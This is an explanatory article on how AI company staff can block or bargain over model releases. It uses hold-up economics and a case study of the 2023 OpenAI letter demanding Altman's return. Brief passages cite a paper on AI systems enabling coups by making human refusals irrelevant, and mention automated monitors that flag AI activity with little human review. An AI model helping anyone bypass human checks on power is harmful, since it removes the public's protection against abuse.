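# Employee leverage over AI releases: when staff can block or bargain, and who pays for the concessions

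## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and what power staff have

Employee leverage over AI releases is the ability of an AI company's staff to harm the company if it releases a model over their objections. A release decision is any decision to make a model, or a use of it, available, whether through a public launch or a contract with a single customer such as a defence ministry. Senior executives make these decisions, but they depend on researchers and engineers who are hard to replace. Since 2018, those employees have several times used that dependence to stop a contract, or tried to. Some observers see this as a safety check that works faster than legislation. But staff can also use their leverage to ask for money, jobs or control, and users, the public and others affected by a release have no part in those negotiations.

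### From the test report to the board

Under OpenAI's published procedure, staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and write one report on what they find and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and, according to OpenAI, advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject that advice under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, quotes OpenAI's rule that the chief executive or a designee makes every final go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above leadership, can delay a release until safety concerns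 are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025).

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redoing the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model passes from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers, with determinations that the advisory group "may" review. Titles differ elsewhere in the industry, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found that senior people there still make the consequential go/no-go decisions: chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees, and the responsible scaling officers who administer a company's risk policy. A tester who finds a serious flaw supplies evidence and perhaps advice, but has no vote on the release.

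Shareholders, staff and the public have different stakes in a release. Shareholders collect the profit and can lose no more than they invested, so harm to strangers affects them financially only when it leads to a lawsuit, a new regulation or a lost customer. The public gets the use of the model and bears the harm from accidents and misuse. Staff are somewhere in between. Most draw a salary regardless of when the model ships, they live among the people it will affect, and many own shares that rise if it sells. *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist and published by Brookings in early 2025, argues that staff have less incentive than their leaders to maximise the share price regardless of the consequences. It also concedes that there is no sharp line between workers and owners at these companies. A researcher who takes most of her pay in stock has roughly the same reasons as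 a shareholder to want the launch on time.

### Four sources of staff power

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, borrows a definition of bargaining power from labour economics. A side's power depends on how much it can harm the other side for refusing its demands, and how well it can avoid or withstand its own losses if talks fail. An engineer with a rival job offer can therefore risk a dispute more easily than a colleague with unvested equity, meaning shares the company has promised but that an employee forfeits by leaving too early. Belfield also notes the gap in power between a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning and a gig worker who labels data.

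Formal sign-off is the most orderly of the four sources. Anyone whose signature the procedure requires can veto a decision. At AI companies, the only employees with this power, if any have it, are a few senior officers, such as the responsible scaling officers on Pistillo and colleagues' list. OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a broader version for a single project to build AI of human-level generality, under a board that Congress would empower. Any staff member who feared an imminent and extreme risk could stop the work briefly, but longer pauses would need sign-off from progressively more senior people.

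Staff without a veto may still be able to stop a release in practice, usually by threatening to leave. The threat works because researchers are scarce. Belfield opens with Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because there are not enough of them to go round. An AI technologist told the Brookings author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but by early 2025 standout researchers were receiving packages of $5 million a year or more. DeepMind is an early example of this leverage. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015. According to a New York Times report retold in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (Lovely, 2026), the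 founders grew increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away from the company in 2017. Google raised the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

Refusing particular work is a narrower form of pressure, since the employee keeps the job and withholds one task. Belfield recounts a similar refusal by collaborators, rather than employees, of KAIST, a South Korean research university. In April 2018, 50 signatories pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST over a centre's work with an arms company, which they feared would lead to autonomous weapons. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. DeepMind employees in Britain who voted to unionise in May 2026 were considering withholding work from their own employer in a "research strike", Lovely writes, citing the Guardian. They would hold back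 work likely to improve Google's Gemini models significantly but continue minor updates, so that managers would find the stoppage hard to detect.

Publicity puts the company's reputation at risk. Belfield thinks large technology companies are especially exposed because they sell to consumers. Staff can also use publicity to appeal to the government. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. Signing a public letter requires little sacrifice from each signatory, which is partly why a company can often wait for the attention to pass. A letter puts more pressure on the company when the people who signed it might also quit.

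### Formal and real authority

On paper, then, staff decide almost nothing, but they may still have some control in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, real authority goes to whoever has the information.

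The model has a principal (a chief executive, say) and an agent (a division manager, or for present purposes the head of a testing team). They face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one is bad enough that picking blind is worse than doing nothing. The principal puts in effort and learns the payoffs with probability $E$; the agent does the same and learns them with probability $e$. If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite project, worth $B$ to her. If only the agent knows, he recommends *his* favourite, and she accepts it because her alternative is to guess. His favourite is worth on average $\alpha B$ to her, where $\alpha$, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

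$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

The second term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority, which occur with probability $(1-E)e$. Suppose an overloaded executive has a 20% chance of understanding a model's risks herself, and her testers have a 90% chance. The testers' recommendation then decides the matter 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), although the executive could always overrule them. Aghion and Tirole list the conditions that raise this share, and several seem to fit an AI company before a launch: a boss with too much to supervise, an urgent decision, and more than one superior to satisfy.

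When a boss can overrule her subordinates, they have less reason to investigate in the first place. Letting them decide encourages them to investigate more, but she gives up control. Subordinates whose goals differ enough from hers may also withhold information because they fear what she would do with it. A company that wants candid safety test results therefore has some reason to commit in advance to acting on them.

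The model fits a release decision badly in one respect, which is that its uninformed principal does nothing. An executive who has a finished AI model, a training bill of possibly hundreds of millions of dollars and customers waiting is under pressure to release, and she may take the testers' silence as approval. Information therefore gives staff less power to stop a launch than the 72% suggests, unless they can also convince her that the danger is real or make the launch expensive.

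The distinction also applies to OpenAI's board committee. The committee has the formal authority to delay a release, but company leadership briefs it on safety evaluations, as OpenAI explained when it set up the arrangement. A committee that hears only from executives can approve whatever they propose. Employees who write to the board directly give the committee the independent information it most lacks.

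Staff may not keep their informational advantage for long. Executives can reorganise the people who hold it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Automation is probably the larger threat to this advantage. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. AI agents also summarise and analyse the results of safety tests. Employees who rely on those summaries know little about a model that their managers could not also read. Outsiders are also gaining some access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will see some of the internal material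 its researchers use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but judges it short of the employee-level access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of the four assessors is Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work.

### Should staff be a check on leaders?

The simplest argument for giving staff a say over releases is that they have better information. People who build and test a model find its faults before anyone else, and they can judge better than a regulator which fixes would help and which would backfire. The Brookings author adds that they can act much faster than a legislature, and even calls them society's first and last line of defence.

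A second argument is that a leader who needs many people's cooperation cannot do something that most of them find abhorrent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the extreme case. Anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. The paper warns that AI systems able to do that work could make such refusals irrelevant. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a chief executive who wants to release a model that the company's own tests show to be dangerous, because staff have to prepare the model, secure it and keep it running.

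The argument supports the leverage staff have when many of them would independently refuse the same outrageous order. It lends little support to one indispensable engineer with a veto, whose objection might be wise, mistaken or self-interested. Staff leverage is also temporary. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, a figure Pistillo and colleagues cite to explain why companies want people out of the loop. The people who hold up the work have leverage over it, but the delay also makes them the next candidates for automation. In his title, Lovely advises AI workers to use their power while they have it.

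The Brookings author is enthusiastic but suspects that no single employee can stop a release, because leaders control the budgets and others are ready to replace anyone who resigns in protest. Lovely thinks staff can influence whether a company signs a Pentagon contract but does not expect them to turn the company away from what it most wants to build.

The harder objection concerns whose interests staff serve when they win. Nobody elected them, and they chose to work at an AI company. According to the Brookings author, companies sometimes prefer to hire "true believers" who will criticise less. Many staff also hold equity, so a long delay costs them money. They can use their leverage for purposes other than stopping a release, too. In November 2023 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had dismissed. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling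 AI Companies “No”*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the strongest form of the objection, that people whose expertise is in making AI more capable should have no veto over efforts to shut that work down. This objection is much stronger against a workforce that can block a pause than against a staff veto that can only delay a release.

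Even staff with good motives may want things that outsiders do not. People outside the company disagree about whether engineers who refuse a military contract are protecting civilians from a carelessly built weapon or overriding an elected government's view of what its armed forces need. A patient waiting for a medical tool may want it released earlier than a cautious tester does. Outsiders cannot instruct the staff who bargain on the public's behalf.

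The labour economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff, whom Belfield cites, distinguished two faces of a trade union. One uses monopoly power over labour to raise members' wages; the other gives employees a collective voice, so that they can correct problems at work without quitting. Belfield considered the second more relevant to AI. That was a reasonable reading of 2018 and 2019, when the best-known protests concerned weapons, censorship and sexual harassment. But both faces rely on the same threats, and a company under pressure may find it cheaper to answer a safety complaint with money, as Google seems to have done in 2017. Judging whether staff leverage protects anyone outside the company therefore requires looking at each dispute in which staff could block a release, to see what they asked for, what they got, and who paid for the concessions.

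## The hold-up problem, worked through for a release veto

Staff with a release veto can demand the most just before a launch, when the company has already spent its money on the model and needs their consent to earn it back. Economists call this hold-up, in which one side waits until the other has committed resources and then demands better terms. Staff could charge the company for agreeing even to a safe launch, which would discourage it from building models. The company could also pay them to agree to a dangerous launch, which would put people who have no part in the bargain at risk.

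### Spending first, bargaining later

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates hold-up with a peach orchard. The ripe crop is worth $400,000. The farmer has already spent $300,000 on it, and picking and shipping will cost another $50,000, leaving him a normal return of $50,000 on his capital. The pickers then form a union and refuse to work for less than $390,000. If nobody else can pick, the farmer is better off paying, because he keeps $5,000 after spending $5,000 on transport, whereas a rotting crop would bring him nothing. He can't recover the $300,000 either way. But the pickers can do this only once, because the farmer will not invest in another crop if he expects them to make the same demand.

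The amount at risk depends on the next-best alternative. In another of their examples, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, and the only other interested customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can push the rent down towards $3,500 before the owner would do better to switch customers, so the owner could lose up to $2,000 a day. The owner can also pressure the publisher, who may have no other press available that night, by alleging breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs.

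A complete contract signed in advance would prevent all this, but an employment contract cannot list every flaw that testers might find in a model that does not exist yet, or specify which flaws justify refusing to sign off. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights that a contract spells out from residual rights, which cover whatever it leaves open. The owner normally holds the residual rights, but a release veto transfers one of them from the company to an employee.

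A publisher who fears being held up by the owner of a printing press can buy the press. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that bringing a transaction inside a firm reduces opportunism, so an employee is less likely to hold up the company than an independent contractor. Oliver Hart, in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, objected that Williamson never explained precisely how this happens. In any case, AI researchers are already employees, and the company cannot buy the skill in their heads. As Klein and colleagues point out, the law forbids slavery, so firms that depend on human skill have to rely on contracts.

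### A safe release worth 100

Suppose a model is finished and safe. The firm would earn $100 million by releasing it with the consent of the staff who hold a veto. Without their consent, it would have to replace them and launch late, and would earn $40 million. That $40 million is the firm's fallback, or what it gets without an agreement. The staff's fallback is zero, since they would receive nothing beyond their normal pay. The surplus, or what the two sides together gain by agreeing, is therefore $60 million.

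Economists often assume that the two sides split the surplus equally, which is called the Nash bargaining solution. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) justifies this assumption with a model in which the firm and an employee take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small chance of ending the talks for good. Neither can then hold out for much more than half. In the example, staff get 30 and the firm gets 70, which is its fallback of 40 plus the other 30.

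The release still goes ahead, and so far staff have only taken money from shareholders. The damage comes earlier, when the firm decides whether to develop the model. If the model would cost 80 to develop and bring in 100, it is worth building. But a firm that foresees the bargain expects to keep only 70 and lose 10, so it never starts. Users lose a safe product, and staff lose the 30 they hoped to extract.

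The split need not be equal for this result to hold. If staff get more than a third of the surplus, the firm keeps less than 80 and the project does not go ahead. Both sides would gain if staff could promise beforehand to ask for only 15, which would leave the firm a profit of 5. Stole and Zwiebel assume that employees cannot make such promises, because they are free to quit and can reopen wage talks at any time before production.

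### More signatures, or fewer people

If three people each hold a separate veto, four parties have to agree, and each gets a quarter of the surplus. The three veto-holders obtain 15 apiece, and the firm keeps 55. In general, a release worth $V$ with everyone's consent and $F$ without it leaves the firm with

$$F + \frac{V-F}{n+1}$$

when there are $n$ veto-holders. With ten of them, it would keep about 45, barely more than its fallback.

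*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) describes the same effect on a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a tycoon on board would value at 240. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with her, expects half of the 240, and learns the cuisine. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs his agreement too and expects only a third, or 80. That is less than the 100 the training requires, so the chef does not learn it. Another skipper could contribute just as much, but this skipper's right to keep the chef off the boat is enough to stop the investment.

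Staff also get less if they can stand in for one another. Stole and Zwiebel show that, if workers could earn nothing elsewhere, the firm keeps the average of what it would earn with none of them, one, two, and so on up to all of them. With three indispensable veto-holders, those earnings are 40, 40, 40 and 100, which average 55. If a signature from any one of the three were enough, the earnings would be 40, 100, 100 and 100, so the firm would keep 85 and each of the three would get 5.

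A union that bargained for all three would get 30 in either case. The interchangeable signatories would double their combined take by uniting, while the indispensable ones would drop from 45 to 30. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) reaches the same conclusion with a different bargaining model, in which groups of workers organise jointly if they can replace each other and separately if they complement each other. Ordinary engineers thus have more reason to act together than a few officers who each hold a veto.

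The equal shares depend on the bargaining rules. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found a mistake in a proof that Stole and Zwiebel published in 1996. If the firm settles with workers one after another, those at the front of the queue get more, because the firm can recover part of any extra dollar it gives them by paying less to those behind. By the same reasoning, three successive veto-holders would obtain 30, 15 and 7.5, and the firm would keep 47.5. Brügemann and colleagues restore equal shares by changing the rules slightly, so that a worker who rejects the firm's offer goes to the back of the queue.

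Automation improves the firm's fallback. If AI systems could do enough of the veto-holders' work for the firm to earn 90 without them, the surplus would shrink to 10. A single veto-holder would get 5 and the firm would keep 95, so the project costing 80 would be worth starting. The union drives of 2026, discussed below, offer some evidence of how far automation has already weakened staff leverage.

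A firm may also automate more than it should. Raising its fallback from 40 to 90 increases what it keeps by 25, so it would pay up to 25 for automation that added nothing to the model's earnings. Stole and Zwiebel find that firms that bargain with their employees over-invest in capital that makes an extra worker less valuable, under-invest in capital that makes one more valuable, and hire too many people. In one example, one worker produces 6, a second adds only 1, and either could earn 2 elsewhere. The firm would hire only one worker if it could pay the going wage of 2. If it has to bargain, it pays a lone worker 4 and keeps 2, but with two workers it pays each about 2.33 and keeps 2.33, so it hires the second mainly to weaken the first one's bargaining position. An AI company could similarly train a spare team of testers to make the existing team easier to replace.

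### A safety veto for sale

Now suppose the model has a flaw that would cost the firm $c = 20$ to fix. The fix is worth $w = 15$ to the tester who holds the veto, perhaps because she uses the model herself or would be ashamed of an accident. It is worth $h = 40$ to outsiders, meaning users and the public. Assume also that the firm values the release enough to make the fix if that is the only way to get her signature.

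If the firm's rules bar side payments, meaning money or favours unrelated to the safety objection, the tester withholds her consent until the firm fixes the flaw. The fix costs the firm 20 and brings 55 in benefits, 15 to the tester and 40 to outsiders. If the rules allow side payments, the firm will pay up to 20 to avoid the fix, and the tester will accept anything above 15. If they split the gain equally, she sells her veto for 17.5. She and the firm are then each 2.5 better off than with the fix, and outsiders lose the 40 it would have brought them.

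A sale is possible whenever the fix costs the firm more than it is worth to the veto-holder, so $w < c$. It does more harm than good if the fix would have been worth its cost to everyone together, so $c < w + h$. The condition for a harmful sale is therefore

$$w < c < w + h.$$

In the example, the fix costs 20, which is between the limits of 15 and 55. The limits differ by $h$, the harm to outsiders, so the range of fixes that a veto-holder would wrongly sell grows with that harm. Cheap fixes are fairly secure even without a rule against payments. If this fix cost 12, below the lower limit, the firm could not offer the tester enough to give it up.

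Shares in the company lower the price of a tester's consent. If she owned a quarter of the firm, she would bear a quarter of the cost of the fix, or 5, so its net worth to her would fall from 15 to 10. The other owners would save 15 by skipping it, and they could buy her consent for something between 10 and 15. Her shares would not change which fixes she was willing to sell, because a deal would still benefit both sides whenever $w < c$, but they could lead her to drop an objection without payment. An owner of more than three-quarters of the firm would waive this fix for nothing, even under a strict ban, because her share of the cost would exceed 15. No engineer owns that much of an AI company, but a group acting together could more realistically hold a large percentage.

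Banning side payments has a drawback too. Suppose the fix costs 70 instead of 20 but its benefits are still 55, so it is no longer worth making. A tester who cannot sell her veto will still insist on the fix, because she gains 15 and pays nothing, and the fix will waste a net 15. If she could sell, she and the firm would agree on a price of about 42.5 and leave the flaw alone. A quarter share would also solve this problem, because she would bear 17.5 of the cost for a benefit of 15 and would have no reason to insist.

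The table compares each outcome with releasing the flawed model and paying nobody.

| Cost of fix | Rule | Firm | Veto-holder | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 70 | No veto | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Veto, side payments barred | −20 | +15 | +40 | +35 |
| 20 | Veto, side payments allowed | −17.5 | +17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | Veto, side payments barred | −70 | +15 | +40 | −15 |
| 70 | Veto, side payments allowed | −42.5 | +42.5 | 0 | 0 |

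In either case, a veto that staff can sell only moves money from the firm to the veto-holder and gives outsiders nothing. A ban on selling it gains 35 when the fix costs 20 and loses 15 when it costs 70. If those were the only two possibilities, the ban would be worthwhile as long as the cheaper fix came up more than 30% of the time.

### Why Coase's result fails here

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that harm is reciprocal. Stopping a factory's smoke spares the neighbours but hurts the factory, so the choice is which harm to allow. Later economists drew from the article the Coase theorem, which holds that if everyone affected can bargain without cost, they will reach the efficient outcome no matter who holds the right at the start. In the example, the tester and the firm bargain without cost but still reach a result 35 worse than the fix.

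The theorem fails because outsiders are not part of the talks. If they could join, they would pay up to 40 to keep the fix, and the firm would pay at most 20 to avoid it, so they could outbid the firm for the tester's veto. If the firm instead had the right to release the flawed model, outsiders could pay it slightly more than 20 to repair the flaw. The firm would make the fix in both cases, and who held the right at the start would determine only who paid for it.

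In practice, millions of users cannot negotiate with a tester they have never heard of about a flaw the company has not disclosed, and each would prefer to let the others pay. This might not have surprised Coase. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), he never set out to offer a theorem, and his negotiated solutions were "little more than a convenient fiction" for exposing errors in the theory he was attacking.

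### How far the assumptions hold

The examples assume that the firm believes the staff's threat. Klein and colleagues observe that a press owner's threat to pull out can be credible even when it would be illegal, because a newspaper loses so much in the short time before a court could act. They add that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry, generally do not. An AI company racing a competitor to launch is more like a newspaper than a book publisher.

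Staff can also have less bargaining power when carrying out their threat would hurt them. If the staff in the first example would forfeit unvested equity worth 20 by quitting, their fallback is −20 and the surplus rises to 80. Their half is 40, so they end up with 20 instead of 30, while the firm keeps 80 and breaks even on the project it would otherwise have abandoned. A tester who can refuse to sign and still keep her job therefore has more bargaining power than colleagues who have to threaten to leave.

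Staff who expect to bargain over the next model have reason to limit their demands. Klein and colleagues suggest that a farmer could pay a union a little extra each season, which the union would lose if it broke its word at harvest time. Such payments work less well on someone about to leave. A researcher who expects an AI system to replace her next year has little to lose by making one very large demand now.

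Interchangeable staff would gain most from acting together, but they also find it hardest. When any one signature is enough, a union of three obtains 30, or 10 each. The firm could offer one member 11 to sign alone and would then keep 89 instead of 70. The union may not survive that offer unless its members trust one another or can punish a defector.

Hart and Moore assume that both sides can see what is at stake when they bargain. That is seldom true in a release dispute, because testers usually know more about the flaw, executives know more about the money, and nobody can observe how much a tester cares. Someone who places no value on the fix can still demand it and then accept up to 20 to drop the matter, much as the press owner invents a breakdown. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders struggle to tell opportunism from a good-faith change of terms, and suggest impartial arbitration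 as a partial remedy. Executives can exploit the same uncertainty by dismissing a sincere warning as a bargaining tactic.

Full information also guarantees that the two sides settle, so nobody blocks a release in these examples, though real talks do break down. Hart and Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership*, later called the standard approach restrictive and proposed adding behavioural elements to explain why parties sometimes fail to reach efficient agreements.

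The assumption that matters most for outsiders is that the tester will give up the fix if paid enough. Suppose the 15 covers only her personal stake, and she also counts harm to outsiders at some fraction $a$ of its full weight. The fix is worth $15 + 40a$ to her, so she refuses to give it up for 20 or less if $a$ is above one-eighth. Fairly modest concern for strangers is therefore enough to protect a cheap fix. If the fix cost 50, she would have to count their harm at more than seven-eighths of its full weight, which is a lot to expect of anyone. A tester who would not sell at any price protects outsiders in every case, but she also insists on the fix that costs 70.

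Klein and colleagues are less favourable to principle, suggesting in a footnote that "idealistic" union leaders may create less wealth than "corrupt" ones who treat the union as their own property, because an owner would protect the union's reputation for keeping agreements. This worry is reasonable for the farmer, whose dispute with the pickers is only about money. But it fits a safety veto badly, because the company can pay a leader who cares about future income to overlook a danger.

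### Why leaders may refuse to grant a veto

The firm does worse in every row of the table that has a veto than it does without one. On a safe release, a veto that staff can sell costs it a further 30. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) summarises the lesson of Hart and Moore's article as a warning against letting inessential people block the creation of value. To shareholders, a tester whose signature adds nothing to revenue is inessential in this sense, even if she is the only person who can prevent the harm of 40 to outsiders.

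Leaders might still grant the veto if it made customers trust the model enough to pay more for it. Without a veto, the firm keeps 100 from a safe release. If a veto persuaded customers to pay $x$ more and left the fallback at 40, the surplus would be $60 + x$ and the firm would keep $70 + x/2$. Because the veto-holder would take half of the surplus, the firm would be better off only if $x$ were above 60.

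Hart and Moore also separate control over an asset from a claim on its profits. A company can give employees shares without any say over how it uses its models, as AI companies largely do.

Refusing staff a veto also has a drawback, because a company can hold up its staff too. A tester may spend years learning methods that are useful only on her employer's systems. The company can then hold down her pay or ignore her findings, and if she foresees this, she will learn less. Hart and Moore conclude that control should go to whoever's investment matters most, or to whoever is indispensable. Executives who have just paid for a model will probably consider their own investment first.

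Refusing staff a formal veto also does not end their power to block a release, because they can still leave. Leaders who anticipate trouble can respond through hiring. *The Union Threat* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2010) models non-union firms that distort their hiring to keep workers from organising. The preference for "true believers" that the Brookings author describes could serve the same purpose at an AI company.

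In one respect, leaders would find it easier to accept a veto that staff could not sell. If the tester can receive nothing for her consent, she has no reason to withhold it from a safe model, and the firm keeps the full 100. The firm then pays only when she finds a flaw she wants fixed, although the fix could cost far more than buying her consent would. A ban on selling consent would be hard to enforce, since the firm could reward her with a promotion a year later.

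## OpenAI, November 2023: staff threaten to leave and the board gives way

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees had no vote on who ran the company, but nearly all of them threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within five days. The dispute was not about a particular model, but the board was the only body that could overrule Altman on a launch, and the employees forced some of its directors out. The employees were about to sell shares in a deal that depended on his return.

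### Five days

A non-profit governed OpenAI, so its directors' first duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, rather than to shareholders. On Friday 17 November four of them dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors who held no OpenAI shares, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Brockman quit that day, and SiliconANGLE (2023) named three senior researchers who were also leaving, including the head of a team that evaluated risks from AI.

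Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, joined other investors that weekend in trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, told a director on Sunday night that she planned to bring both men back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

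The staff's letter reached the board on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes its main passage. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. They would do so "imminently" unless every current director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former US congressman. Staff asked for no money and no change to any model. Sutskever, who now said he regretted his part in the dismissal, signed the letter even though he was one of the directors it called on to resign.

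Reports of how many people signed differ mainly because employees kept adding their names all day. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* gives an early figure. Vance, Ludlow and Savov, in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, counted about 600 of roughly 770 employees, and the South China Morning Post reported more than 700. By the end of Monday the total was 747 of 770, or 97%, according to unnamed people with direct knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Milmo and Montgomery wrote in the Guardian of "nearly all" of 700 employees, which seems to describe the same event with a rounded staff total.

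On Tuesday night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return.

### What each side could fall back on

The directors were within their rights, and nobody could easily overrule them. Most of the venture capital firms had invested by buying shares in April, which gave them a cut of the profits but "no actual control" (Fortune, 2023). They were exploring legal action anyway. According to The Irish Times, the board was still willing on Monday to find out whether staff would really quit.

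Staff were threatening to quit and leave the directors in charge of a company with almost no employees. In the surplus model, this worsens the board's fallback, so the board should concede more. But these directors had no shares to lose, and the staff letter said the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed this under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said Toner had made the remark, or something blunter, when executives warned her that OpenAI would collapse without Altman. A board that preferred no OpenAI to one under Altman would have had little reason to fear a walkout.

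Microsoft's offer removed that option. If staff moved to Microsoft, they could continue much the same work under Altman, with no non-profit board above them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman would be working with Microsoft wherever he ended up. So even directors who cared only about safety had a reason to settle, because at OpenAI they could still influence who would supervise him. The directors seem to have looked for an alternative. Sutskever testified that the board held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended almost at once. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, attributes the end of the crisis to the threat of a brain drain and to Microsoft's job guarantee.

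The staff's fallback was weaker than the letter implied. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, according to Wccftech. One employee doubted that Microsoft would compensate them for the OpenAI shares they would lose, and another said that nobody wanted to work there. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". But the directors could not know how many people were bluffing, and rivals were courting the same researchers, with Salesforce offering to match the pay of any who resigned.

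The planned share sale also affected how believable the threat was. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, up from $29 billion in the April sale. If the number of shares had stayed the same, a holding that would have sold for about $340,000 in April would now bring $1 million. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December, but Thrive had not yet wired the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The South China Morning Post, however, reported that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that he would return. Some investors were also considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

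Unvested equity normally discourages people from quitting. OpenAI strengthened that deterrent by pressing departing employees over equity, as Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024) reported from leaked documents. But Altman's dismissal had put the value of everyone's shares in doubt. Employees who stayed on under Shear might lose the share sale anyway, so leaving would cost them less than it would have a week earlier. Only Altman's return was likely to save the sale. The shares therefore gave staff a reason to threaten the board, and the doubt about their value made it more plausible that staff would actually leave.

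### Why 747 people signed

Some staff said they threatened to leave because of money. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". This comes from one anonymous person, but the same could be true of hundreds of colleagues who would never have said it to a reporter.

The signatures are a poor measure of staff loyalty to Altman, though that loyalty was real. Murati signed the letter, but in testimony played in May 2026 at the trial in Musk's lawsuit, she said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she still wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of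 a "consistent pattern of lying", but Fortune (2026) reports that he said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she expected staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft was even less likely to take safety seriously. Her testimony, described in a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, is the clearest evidence that some people signed for the sake of the mission. Campbell was a witness for Musk, whose lawyers argued that OpenAI had neglected safety, so she had some reason to explain why she had helped bring Altman back. Still, her account is plausible for a safety researcher that week, and it fits the choice Microsoft had created.

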